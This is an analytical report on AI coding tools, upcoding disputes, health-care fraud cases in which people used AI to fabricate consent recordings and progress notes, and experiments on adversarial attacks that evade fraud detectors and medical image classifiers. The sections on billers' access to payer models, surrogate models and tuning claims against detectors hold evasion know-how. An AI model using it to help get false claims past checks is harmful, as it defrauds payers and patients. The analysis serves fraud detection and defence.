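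Upcoding also became common without machine learning. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, relative to earlier coding practices. Insurers now allege that software has made upcoding faster and cheaper.

### The insurers' case against AI coding tools

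In September 2025 the chief executive of Centene, a large Medicaid insurer, complained that in some places patients who came to the emergency room with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", as Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and insurers pay far more for treating it than for treating a fever.

Insurers typically pay hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, based on a category called a diagnosis-related group. Certain secondary diagnoses count as complications and move the stay into a higher-paying category. According to Ericson, about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes can do this. A tool that finds one more such diagnosis in the record can raise the bill without any change in treatment.

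The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of private insurers, published the most detailed evidence in March 2026. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims made between April 2022 and March 2025 under plans with about 62 million members. They measured the share of stays coded as complex and estimated the cost of changes in that share by comparing spending later in the period with what it would have been at the earlier share. Hospital spending per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and they attributed about a fifth of the rise to coding.

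In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew most, its share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the others. Some gap in growth was inevitable because Wennberg and colleagues chose the first group for its growth. Those hospitals also started below the others, which suggests that some had been under-coding. But they ended above the others, so catching up cannot explain all of the increase.

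Wennberg and colleagues then checked whether treatment had risen along with the diagnoses. At hospitals with the fastest growth in coded anemia after childbirth, the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity stays, while blood transfusions rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. They describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat, which slightly understates a 50 percent rise from a small base, but coded diagnoses tripled over the same period.

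One insurer also checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the same diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for anemia. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the study, because a doctor compared the codes with the records. But the audit covered only one outlier, and the insurer that ran it had money at stake. The published account omits the number of charts reviewed and the criteria used.

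A second association study, released in September, found that codes for partial intestinal blockage in major bowel surgery rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33 percent (Niasse, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, 2026). Anemia diagnoses again rose without more transfusions. The association noted that a single laboratory value can suggest some of these diagnoses, which makes them easy for software to find (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026).

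The two studies produced several dollar figures, which cover different things.

| Estimated extra spending | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | One anemia code in maternity stays, in the plans studied | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| $663 million | Inpatient coding nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient coding nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
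| $942 million | More complex inpatient coding, for Blue Cross companies | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

The figures cannot be added together because they overlap, with secondary conditions accounting for $653 million of the $942 million. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* attributes the $22 million to a single year, whereas Wennberg and colleagues attribute it to the whole period. Wennberg and colleagues do not derive either of the two national figures. Those come from another announcement, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, which describes them as spending that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding.

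They also did not compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that did not. Their evidence that AI contributed to the rise in coding consists of timing, surveys of adoption and vendors' press releases. In one survey, 60 percent of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents were testing or using ambient scribes in fall 2024, and 45 percent were testing or using software that assigns codes by itself. Coding rose as hospitals adopted these tools, but the study cannot show how much of the rise the software caused.

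### How hospitals and billing companies reply

Hospitals object on medical grounds that a missing transfusion does not disprove anemia. In the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Payer study* (2026), the association's Shawn Stack points out that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation. Ericson adds that staff usually treat heavy bleeding after birth with drugs and fluids first. She also accepts that some hospitals may over-report anemia and that some consulting companies have pushed the boundaries. The objection weakens the comparison with transfusions but not the chart audit, unless the auditors' criteria were too strict.

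The American Hospital Association argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and simpler care has moved out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex their patients are. But the index depends on the diagnosis codes hospitals assign, so more aggressive coding would raise it too.

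Billing companies say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health leans toward the same explanation after studying six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. At these systems, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose between 2018 and 2024 by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. The study had no comparison group, and the period includes the 2021 change in billing rules and several years before scribes became common.

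Fraud could occur without a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated systems. Hospitals facing the same payment rules could buy similar software and separately neglect to check it, and reckless disregard is enough for liability under the False Claims Act. The paper's argument that fraud is unlikely because it would require such a conspiracy therefore fails.

Hospitals also accuse insurers of automating the opposite error, "downcoding," which means paying for a cheaper code than the provider billed. The American Hospital Association says some insurers do this with automated edits, without reading the medical record, and often reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with both sides, confirms that some insurers use algorithms to adjust unusually high visit codes. It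 adds that their methods vary and are poorly documented, and that nobody yet knows the effect on costs. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict them.

Downcoding can hurt honest providers who never used the software. If an insurer cuts payments across the board, a small rural hospital with no AI tools loses money even though it never gained any from more intensive coding. An insurer that lowers a code without reading the record also cannot know whether the visit was complex.

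Insurers are in an awkward position themselves. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage insurers, which are paid more for sicker members. UnitedHealth Group owns both the largest of these insurers and Optum, whose AI coding product runs at more than 100 health systems, according to the Becker's article *UnitedHealthcare CEO*.

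### What higher coding can show about fraud

A rise in complex codes can come from sicker patients, fuller records of the same patients, or false codes. Claims data give only the total. A sharp rise at a few hospitals is more likely to reflect a change in local practice than in the population's health, but fuller records would also produce that pattern. Hannah Neprash, a health economist whom HFMA quotes, thinks the truth about care and coding is "probably somewhere in between".

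Comparing doctors who use AI scribes with doctors who don't gives a better estimate of the software's effect. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, made this comparison within one health system and found that scribe use was associated with higher productivity and revenue. But UCSF, the university where they work, acknowledges that the gains could reflect more services or a change in coding. The doctors who used the scribes had also volunteered, so they may differ from other doctors.

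A chart audit can establish whether the record supports a code. Proving fraud also requires evidence of intent, such as an email telling coders to ignore the chart. Wennberg and colleagues say they are not judging providers' intent. The association's summary of their work is less careful and calls the pattern upcoding.

Accurate coding will also raise spending if payers set their prices when hospitals recorded only some of their patients' illnesses, and hospitals now record all of them. Participants in the Peterson institute's workshop generally favored adjusting prices in response. An insurer may have good reason to want lower prices without having a case for fraud, and the $942 million estimate is better evidence for lowering prices than for alleging fraud.

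### Estimating how many codes are false

The transfusion comparison rests on the sensible idea that a real illness has consequences an invented one lacks. In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method and tried it on Medicare Advantage. A private insurer in that program might report different diagnoses because it has changed its members' health, which they call genuine modification, or because it is reporting illnesses that members do not have.

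The method needs one set of data that people had no reason to falsify and another that they may have falsified. It also needs an outcome that the illness affects, such as death within the year. The misreporting rate is the share of reported diagnoses that are false:

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

Here τ′ is the illness's expected effect on the outcome among people the insurer coded as having it, estimated from the honest data. The term τ is the observed difference in outcome between people with and without the code in the insurer's data, after adjusting for their other characteristics. The last term, δ′, is the effect the illness would be expected to have on people without the code.

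Suppose that in the honest data an illness raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points for everyone. The insurer's members with the code for that illness, however, have a risk only 7 points higher than its members without the code. The share of coded members who do not have the illness is then (10 − 7) / 10, or 30 percent. Their normal risk lowers the coded group's average.

This works only under strong assumptions. Everyone who has the illness must have the code, so that every error raises the payment. The data must include every important factor that affects both the illness and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm. Among similar people, the illness must also have the same effect in both datasets.

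Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on loan applications simulated from the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Some of the simulated applicants falsely reported having a job. The method correctly estimated the rate of lying even when other applicants had really found work. A standard anomaly detector failed because a false report of employment looks the same as a true one.

The Medicare test covered people who had moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, and used their diagnoses from before the move to adjust for earlier health. The true misreporting rate was unknown, so the test compared diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment with diagnoses that do not. The estimated misreporting rates were close to zero for the two diagnoses that do not raise payment and clearly above zero for the two that do, including malnutrition, which Medicare later removed from the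 payment formula. For the one payment-raising diagnosis that was broken down by company, two of five insurers had rates statistically distinguishable from zero.

That contrast supports the method, but the assumption of an honest baseline is questionable. Hospitals in traditional Medicare have an incentive to misreport diagnoses because a complication can raise the payment for a stay, yet Zapzalka and colleagues assume that nobody there has such an incentive. Wennberg and colleagues cite a government finding that hospitals' Medicare billing shifted toward higher severity from 2014 to 2019.

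Thorough coding could also look dishonest. If private insurers record mild cases that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, members coded with a condition will be less likely to die than the honest data predict, and the formula will count some true diagnoses as false. It could make this error with mild, true diagnoses that software finds in the record.

The method also becomes imprecise when an illness has little effect on the outcome, because the formula divides by that effect. Anemia after childbirth rarely kills, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from deaths about how often hospitals invent the diagnosis. The researcher would need a different outcome, preferably one the hospital does not control.

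An earlier paper by Chang and colleagues, *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), aimed only to rank organizations by their tendency to manipulate, based on what each would report about similar people. Zapzalka and colleagues note that this approach can only partly identify how much each organization misreports and does not separate misreporting from genuine change. A ranking may be enough for an agency to decide whose charts to review first. Neither method identifies the individual false codes or the people who knew about them.

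## What dishonest billers learn from denials and audits

A biller who plans to upcode, or to bill for care never given, needs some idea of what the payer will accept. The biller's access to the payer's system affects how much they can find out and how many claims are refused in the process.

### Four levels of access

Someone with a working copy of the payer's model would have the fullest access. They could test any number of invented claims and calculate gradients, as Deep Claim does, to find the fields that most influence the model's output. The payer would notice nothing, because no claim would reach it.

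A person who sees only the model's scores learns less from each test but can still measure progress. In the invented scan claim, adding prior authorization lowered the probability of denial from 0.73 to 0.50. If the payer refused every claim above 0.40, it would refuse both versions, and only a biller who saw the scores would know that the change had helped.

Most billers see only the insurer's decisions on their claims and the reason codes that come with denials. To get each decision, they must submit a real claim in a provider's name, and the response may take weeks.

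A biller with enough of a payer's past decisions can train a surrogate model, which imitates a review system the biller can't inspect. A denial-prediction model is a surrogate for the payer's decisions, even when a hospital uses it honestly. The user can test claims on it freely, but its predictions are reliable only as far as it matches the payer's system.

Who has which kind of access is largely a matter of inference, since people who cheat insurers rarely publish their methods.

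| Access | Who could plausibly have it | Cost to the biller |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's model | An insider at the payer, its contractor or its software supplier | A bribe or a theft, but no refused claims |
| The model's scores | The same insiders, or an investigator who works with the scores | An insider's help with each test, but no refused claims |
| Paid-or-denied answers | Any provider or billing company, and any outsider who manages to enroll as a provider | Days or weeks per answer, and some refused claims |
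| A surrogate model | A large hospital system, a billing company or a software vendor's customer | Years of past claims or a subscription, then few refused claims |

A billing company can learn from far more denials than a single practice can. Medicare denies 10 percent of Part B claims. At that rate, a practice that sends 5,000 claims a year sees about 500 denials, while a company that bills for 200 such practices sees about 100,000. A small practice would need decades to collect as much data as Jadoon and colleagues used for their model, although a rougher model might need far less. An outsider who has just set up a sham clinic could hire a billing company or buy a tool.

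All these answers are about payment. A payer does not notify a provider when its fraud-scoring model ranks that provider as suspicious, so a biller has almost no data for training a surrogate for that model. The first sign of suspicion may be a suspended payment or a visit from an investigator.

### "Bill your lies correctly"

Criminals were learning from payers' decisions long before hospitals had denial-prediction models. Malcolm Sparrow, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, had studied insurers' fraud controls since the 1990s. In *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System* (2008), he argued that automated payment had made health insurers an ideal target because its designers had honest but error-prone doctors in mind.

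By this account, the software checked only that a claim was correct in form. It compared the price with the allowed range, the treatment with the patient's coverage and the procedure with the diagnosis. It did not check whether the patient was ill or the visit had happened. If a claim failed, the notice explained why, so the sender could get the next one right. The rules were also the same every time, so a thief who got one claim paid could expect payment on 10,000 similar claims for other patients. Even a long run of refusals did not make the payer suspicious of the provider.

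In *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, Sparrow (2009) told a Senate subcommittee that the rule for criminals was to "bill your lies correctly". Sparrow later repeated the phrase in the Los Angeles Times' *An e-ripoff of the U.S*, and argued that other automated public payments had the same weakness. For example, a tax credit for first-time home buyers had paid $9 million to 1,300 prisoners, 241 of whom were serving life sentences.

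Sparrow illustrates the problem with an imaginary crook named Billy, who enrolls as a Medicare provider and buys stolen lists of patients. About one patient in a hundred is dead, deported or in prison. Billy doesn't know which ones, and a claim for a dead patient could expose the scheme. But if Medicare automatically rejects that claim and explains that the patient died before the date of service, Billy crosses the name off the list. Medicare pays the other 99 claims, and the next batch is harder to detect.

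Rejecting an impossible claim saves the payer a small sum but may discard its best evidence against the biller's other claims. Sparrow thought the payer should instead hold every claim from the same source and investigate how the business had produced an impossible one. This could also affect honest suppliers, for example if a wheelchair rental continued after the patient's death. Sparrow considered such cases a small minority and easy to filter out.

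It is much harder to say how common schemes like Billy's were. The inspector general found that Medicare had paid $20.6 million in 1997 for services dated after the patient's death. If those services made up 1 percent of the claims from fraudulent lists, the lists would have brought in about $2 billion. Sparrow acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence on the scale, and the estimate depends on the assumed 1 percent. If the share were 5 percent, the total would be about $400 million.

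### When the payer asks for records

A dishonest provider might pass the desk audits that Sparrow described by falsifying medical records to match the claim, although having to produce evidence should make an audit harder to pass. The payer mailed a request for the records, typically allowed up to 90 days for a reply and assumed that whatever came back was genuine. The reviewer then judged whether the treatment was appropriate and matched the claim. Sparrow wrote that all but the least sophisticated thieves prepared the false record along with the false claim.

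Providers could also learn from the audits. The inspector general's yearly estimate of Medicare overpayments, which came from desk audits of randomly chosen claims, fell from 14 percent in 1996 to 6.3 percent in 2002. The Clinton administration presented the early part of this decline as progress against fraud. Sparrow suggested instead that automation might have reduced clerical errors, or that dishonest providers might have learned that sending a fabricated record would end the inquiry. The estimates cannot show which explanation is right, because the auditors trusted the records throughout.

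Payers also compared each provider's overall billing with that of its peers. These reviews came 6 to 18 months after payment and focused on extreme outliers. A dishonest biller who imitated ordinary billing could avoid them, and one who was noticed could close the business and start again under another provider number. Billers therefore learned which claims would be paid much sooner than they learned which billing patterns looked suspicious.

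### How much of Sparrow's account still holds

Sparrow's fieldwork began in the 1990s with a grant from the National Institute of Justice and led to the book *License to Steal* (1996, revised 2000). In 2009 Sparrow told the Senate that there had been no new field research since. The later articles draw on official reports and prosecutions. Sparrow's statement that committed criminals need at most a few weeks to understand a new control is therefore an expert's judgment from that period, without published timings to support it.

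Some controls have improved since then, beginning with Medicare's Fraud Prevention System in 2011. Providers under suspicion can also no longer count on quick payment. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026), CMS suspended 1,079 providers and revoked the billing privileges of 1,403 in that year's coordinated enforcement action.

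Suspending payment can save large sums. In an announcement about the 2025 takedown, CMS (2025) reported that $4.41 billion from one international scheme was in escrow. But private insurers that sell supplemental coverage to Medicare patients had paid about $900 million, so Medicare's precautions did not protect every payer.

Investigators can also compare claims from different providers, which exposes some false claims that are correct in form. In a $67 million Illinois Medicaid case, prosecutors alleged that one business billed for 500 or more hours of counseling a day, more than its staff could have provided working around the clock. Data analysis showed that some of its patients had been in hospitals elsewhere on the days billed. Prosecutors opened the case within five days of reviewing the financial data. By then, the owner had allegedly moved tens of millions of dollars into investments,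 property and a car dealership, which suggests that no fairly simple check on daily hours had stopped the payments in time.

Much of the older account still applies. Medicare must pay promptly and explain its refusals, and staff read few claims. Fabricated records also remain part of large schemes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2025) describes charges against the owner of ProMD Solutions, a Pakistani billing company that worked with at least 41 addiction clinics in Arizona. The owner allegedly wrote therapy notes for treatment that never took place, which the clinics gave to the state's Medicaid agency during audits. The agency paid about $564 million of the $650 million billed, or 87 percent.

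Fraudsters have also adapted to data analysis. One warning sign of hospice fraud is a high share of patients who leave the hospice alive, because hospices are meant for people who are dying. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), the owner of four Los Angeles hospices allegedly enrolled people who were not terminally ill and worried that this figure would expose the scheme. The owner allegedly paid a mortuary employee $1,000 to $3,000 per person for the identities of people who had already died, billed for hospice care before their deaths, and created backdated medical records to match. The extra deaths would lower the share of patients discharged alive.

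If the allegations are true, the hospice owner tried to evade fraud scoring without having the model or its scores. Knowing one of the indicators was enough to try. Unlike Billy, who wanted to keep dead patients out of his claims, this owner paid to include them, so a rule against billing for the dead would not have helped unless it also caught false dates of care.

### What AI did in the cases of 2025 and 2026

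Prosecutors have mentioned AI in several recent health fraud cases. In these six, it mostly produced false evidence.

| Case | What AI did | Amount | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test kits, genetic tests and equipment billed with the help of a Pakistani call center | Faked patients' consent | $703 million billed, $418 million paid | Charges, June 2025 |
| Patient data sold to laboratories | Faked patients' consent | About $240 million paid | Charges, 2026 |
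| "The Housing Guys", Minnesota | Faked client notes | About $3.5 million stolen | Guilty pleas, February 2026 |
| Four men in a second Minnesota case | Faked records | About $2.2 million stolen | Guilty pleas, July 2026 |
| Divine Youth Counseling, Virginia | Faked progress notes | More than $11 million billed | Charges, early 2026 |
| Troy Health, North Carolina | Supported the recruitment of members | About $1.8 million paid for automatically enrolled members | Non-prosecution agreement, August 2025 |

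The dollar amounts are for whole schemes, not just the parts that depended on AI. In the call-center case, CMS wrote that the defendants allegedly used AI to make recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive certain products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals* alleges more narrowly that the defendants "sometimes" faked consent with AI, and only for Covid-19 test kits. The $703 million total for that case also includes genetic tests and medical equipment.

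In the 2026 laboratory case, the defendant sold laboratories patients' details, billing services and fake recordings of phone calls. The recordings mattered because Medicare covered the kits only if the patient had asked for them. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document alleges that the defendant knew from the recordings' supplier that AI had produced them. According to the department's *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges*, the patients had neither consented to the kits nor received them.

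In Minnesota, two men from Philadelphia signed up people at homeless shelters for a Medicaid program that helped with housing, then billed for services they did not provide to about 230 people. When asked for supporting documents, they invented emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*. The health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), in *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), called these the state's first charges for using AI to further fraud against health programs.

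The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*, about the second Minnesota case, called fraudsters' use of AI "a burgeoning trend". The four men had also used AI to create records after insurers questioned them. Two similar cases in one state program are weak evidence of a national trend. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a global rise of more than 700 percent in deepfake fraud in about a year, but that figure comes from data security vendors and isn't specific to health care.

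These defendants closely fit Sparrow's description of fraud, except that both Minnesota groups made their false records only after someone asked for them. Sparrow would have counted them among the less sophisticated fraudsters. With a chatbot, a fraudster can wait until an audit to fabricate supporting records and still meet the deadline.

Before AI, fraudsters hired people to write false records. In a Michigan case over more than $7 million in claims for psychotherapy that never took place, employees in Mexico wrote the progress notes for doctors to sign, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Metro Detroit Surgeon Was Sentenced*. AI makes this work cheaper and leaves fewer employees who could report the fraud.

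Convincing notes do not fix claims that contradict each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. E'mon Ambers, et al* summarizes the Virginia charges that Divine Youth's staff fabricated progress notes with tools such as ChatGPT. The charges also allege that the agency billed for sessions at impossible and overlapping times, and for face-to-face care in Virginia when a defendant was abroad. A payer could find such conflicts by comparing billed times with each other and with travel records.

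At Troy Health, a small Medicare Advantage insurer, the fraud was in enrollment. Each extra member raised the company's monthly income from Medicare. In its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), Troy admitted that staff had enrolled people without their knowledge or consent. Entering one person by hand normally took 20 to 25 minutes, but on March 2, 2022, Troy used software to enroll more than 300 people about a minute apart.

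It is less clear how much of this was done with AI. Amador Medina and colleagues write that Troy used its AI platform, Troy.ai, for the 300 enrollments. The facts that Troy admitted are more limited, attributing the automatic enrollments to "proprietary data management software" and describing Troy.ai as the platform pharmacies used to submit the names of possible members in return for payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Troy Health, Inc. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement* refers more loosely to "artificial intelligence and automation software".

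Automation also made the fraud easier to notice. Many enrollments had missing or wrong details, including addresses of empty lots or cornfields. CMS noticed the sudden rise in membership and received many complaints from patients and their families. CMS told Troy to call the new members and check that they had meant to join, but some employees just welcomed them and asked if they had questions.

### Whether anyone has used a model to tune false claims

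None of these cases shows anyone using a claims-review model to tune false claims, and in none do prosecutors clearly allege that AI chose the codes. FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme* comes closest, reporting that one defendant admitted using ChatGPT to write fake notes "as well as inflating" the company's billing. This could mean that ChatGPT helped inflate the bills or that the defendant inflated them separately. Even if ChatGPT did help, it is a general chatbot, not a model trained to predict a payer's decisions.

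False coding on a large scale does not require such a model. The Villages Health agreed to pay $541.5 million over allegations that it knowingly submitted improper diagnosis codes to Medicare Advantage insurers between 2020 and 2024. According to Becker's *Villages Health to pay $541.5M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*, the company relied on two internal practices it called "Retrospective Amendments" and "Sprints".

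Someone may have used a model to tune claims without it appearing in the public record. Prosecutors charged 455 defendants in the 2026 takedown alone, and the published summaries usually give each case only a paragraph. Fraud committed with the tools of 2026 also may not reach court for some time. In Troy's case, the agreement came almost three years after the scheme ended in 2022.

Such use would also be hard for a payer to detect, because the payer receives only the final claim, while the rejected drafts stay on the biller's computer or with the software vendor. A false claim adjusted until its predicted risk is low should look like an ordinary clean claim. Amador Medina and colleagues warn that once a model accepts one fraudulent claim as legitimate, similar claims may also escape detection.

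Prosecutors have little reason to look for tuning, because they can often prove fraud without explaining how the defendant chose the billing code. But a fake recording or note is itself evidence of intent to deceive, so prosecutors are more likely to mention AI in charges when it fabricated evidence than when it suggested a diagnosis.

The way cases come to light also biases the evidence. Troy drew attention because enrollment spiked and many people complained, and the Illinois business drew it by billing for impossible hours. A careful biller would use a model to avoid obvious mistakes, and would have no reason to limit its use to the payer's coding rules. Sparrow similarly noted that the known cases of fraud in general may be a small and unrepresentative sample, shaped by where investigators have looked before.

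Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that fraudsters may not need the help. Medicare and its private insurers paid about 59 percent of the amount billed in the call-center case, and Medicare paid 97 percent in the hospice case. Someone who can collect that much with stolen identities and fabricated records would gain little from predicting denials better. Tuning would be more useful to an established provider that wants to upcode many real visits without standing out, and the payer would have trouble distinguishing that from legitimate use of the same software. The best evidence would probably come from an employee who watched it happen, or from a log of a biller trying one diagnosis after another on the same patient's claim.

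## Experiments on evading fraud detectors

Prosecutors have not shown that anyone used a model to tune false claims, but researchers have tested the idea on fraud detectors, mostly ones they built themselves. The researchers alter an input that a detector would catch, or invent a new one, and measure how often the detector wrongly accepts it. Published figures for this share, called the attack success rate, range from zero to 100 percent. How much a high rate matters for insurance depends on how much access to the detector the researchers assumed and whether anyone could have filed the input as a claim.

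### A 99 percent success rate on insurance records

In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) report that an attacker who knew nothing about a detector's training data or internal details could get it to accept fraudulent cases 99 percent of the time. This is one of the highest success rates reported for insurance.

Pang and Li used a public set of 1,000 records with 38 fields. The data appear to come from motor insurance, despite the paper's title. The fields that most influenced their detectors included incident severity, the amount claimed for the vehicle and the policyholder's hobbies. None of the fields they name is a diagnosis or medical procedure.

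The researchers trained five detectors on three-quarters of the records and kept a fifth for testing. The most accurate was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. It classified 82.5 percent of the test records correctly. That is modest, because if three-quarters of the claims were honest, a detector that approved everything would score 75 percent.

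The attack targeted XGBoost and a neural network that was 75 percent accurate. A second network, the generator, turned random numbers into made-up records and used the detector's results to produce records that the detector would misclassify. The attack needed no inside knowledge, but it relied on getting a result for every trial record the generator sent, and a biller would have to file a real claim to get each result.

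The method as described does not require the generated records to have a valid hobby code, amounts that add up or a vehicle that exists, so they may not be fit to file. The records also don't describe any event, because they are made from random numbers, whereas a fraudulent claim misstates what happened. The experiment therefore measured how often a detector mislabeled invented data, not whether the method can disguise a false claim.

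The success rate is also the share of batches sent, not individual claims, that deceived the detector. The paper does not give the batch size or explain when a batch counts as deceptive, and both could greatly affect the rate. If a batch held 32 records and one wrongly accepted record were enough to make it count, a detector that accepted only 15 percent of the records would still produce a success rate above 99 percent. Pang and Li also report that the detectors' accuracy fell to 1 percent, which suggests a stricter count, but they do not explain how they calculated the accuracy figure.

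Random noise did nearly as well as the generator against XGBoost, cutting its accuracy from about 81 percent to 7 percent. The method kept a random change only if it lowered accuracy, and continued until it found one that worked. Even with this selection, the small gap between the two attacks suggests that this detector was easy to mislead and that the generator added little. The experiment gives reason for concern about small detectors that allow unlimited queries, but it is weak evidence about medical claims.

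### Altered medical images

Images are the classic target for such attacks. A year before the policy article that compared upcoding to adversarial attacks, its lead author had begun testing these attacks on medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) trained three networks of a standard design on public image collections and attacked them. They had full access to the network in some attacks. In others, they worked out the changes to the images on a separately trained network of the same design, then tried the altered images on the original.

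| Images and diagnosis | Accuracy before attack | With full access | Through a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin, melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The researchers judged these changes invisible to people. They also tried pasting a visible computed pattern onto the picture, which cut accuracy to below 10 percent even when the pattern was computed on a copy of the network. Pasting in part of a genuine image of the desired diagnosis was much less effective, leaving accuracy between 67.5 and 92.1 percent. So the computed pattern was exploiting a weakness in the network, not just adding false medical evidence.

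Accuracy falls both when the network classifies a healthy patient as sick and when it classifies a sick patient as healthy. A dishonest provider would usually want only the first error, so where accuracy fell only partway, as with the skin images, the figure does not show how often the fraud would work.

A provider could send an altered image, since it is still a valid file, but routine US claims include no images, and the cases in which an altered one would affect payment are hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a neural network confirms the diagnosis from a photograph, and a dermatologist who alters photographs to justify unnecessary operations. They also imagine an insurer altering eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

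The dermatologist could more easily send a photograph of someone else's melanoma than alter the patient's own image. According to the paper, however, retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. An altered image would pass that check because it still shows the right patient. The attack would therefore be most useful against an insurer that relies on a network to read images and also checks whose images they are.

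Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, applied the same kind of attack to an imagined breast cancer claim. They used 116 abnormal mammograms, 64 showing benign tumors and 52 showing malignant ones, plus rotated copies. They had full access to the network that told the two types apart, and they altered the images within a limit on how far any pixel could change. At a limit of 0.005, the network's accuracy fell from 0.959 to 0.691, and at 0.010 it fell to 0.512, close to chance. Larger changes fooled the network more often but were also more likely to look wrong to a trained eye, though the paper reports no test of this with radiologists.

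The test set was small, apparently 123 images, since every accuracy in the results corresponds to a whole number of images out of 123. That is more than the 116 originals, so the set probably included rotated copies. If copies of one mammogram were in both the training and test sets, the network would do worse on new patients than it did in the paper's tests. With 123 images, the fall in accuracy from 0.959 to 0.691 means 33 more mistakes, including cancers that the network called benign.

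A patient with a benign tumor could submit an altered mammogram to claim for cancer, but the fraud would succeed only if the insurer relied on the image. An insurer would normally expect other evidence of cancer, such as a biopsy result. Amerirad and colleagues expect sensitivity audits, which examine how a model's results depend on its inputs and assumptions, to work better when the insurer has more medical data about the patient.

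### Fixed codes and fields the attacker cannot change

An attacker can change a claim in far fewer ways than a picture, because there is no billing code between 99213 and 99214 and the payer can check some fields, such as the patient's age, against its own files.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony measured how much these limits hinder an attack. They used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected applicants as fraudsters, though these people were poor credit risks and were not proven fraudsters. The data do not concern insurance, although a later review describes the target as an insurance fraud detector.

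The detector was an XGBoost model that caught 91 percent of the bad applications in its test set but also raised many false alarms. The researchers assumed that an attacker had the training data and could build a surrogate model to test changes on. They tried to disguise the 82 bad applications that the model had caught.

Three standard attacks designed for images failed every time at first because they stopped as soon as an application's risk score fell below 0.5, while this model rejected anything above 0.192. Fraud detectors often use low thresholds to make up for the rarity of fraud. With the right threshold, the attacks succeeded every time, but they often produced impossible values, such as something other than yes or no in a yes-or-no field. In the worst case, 87 percent of the values were impossible.

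The researchers next required every value to be valid and locked four fields, including age and credit history, that an applicant could not easily change. These constraints made the attacks harder to design, but the attacks still succeeded against this detector on all 82 applications.

In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, enough for approval. Anyone could have submitted that application, though a lender who checked the account could discover that the status was false. The case resembles the invented scan claim, in which one new diagnosis code cut the predicted risk of denial.

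Cartella and colleagues also tried to avoid changing fields that a human reviewer would check. One of the attacks then changed fewer than three of these fields per application, down from about seven. But they had guessed which 10 of the 20 fields a reviewer would check, and nobody reviewed the altered applications.

### Linked fields and billing history

The fields on a claim also depend on one another. If a biller raises the number of units, the charge should usually rise too, and the dates of care have to fall within the hospital stay. An attack that changes only one field may create a contradiction that a simple automated check would catch.

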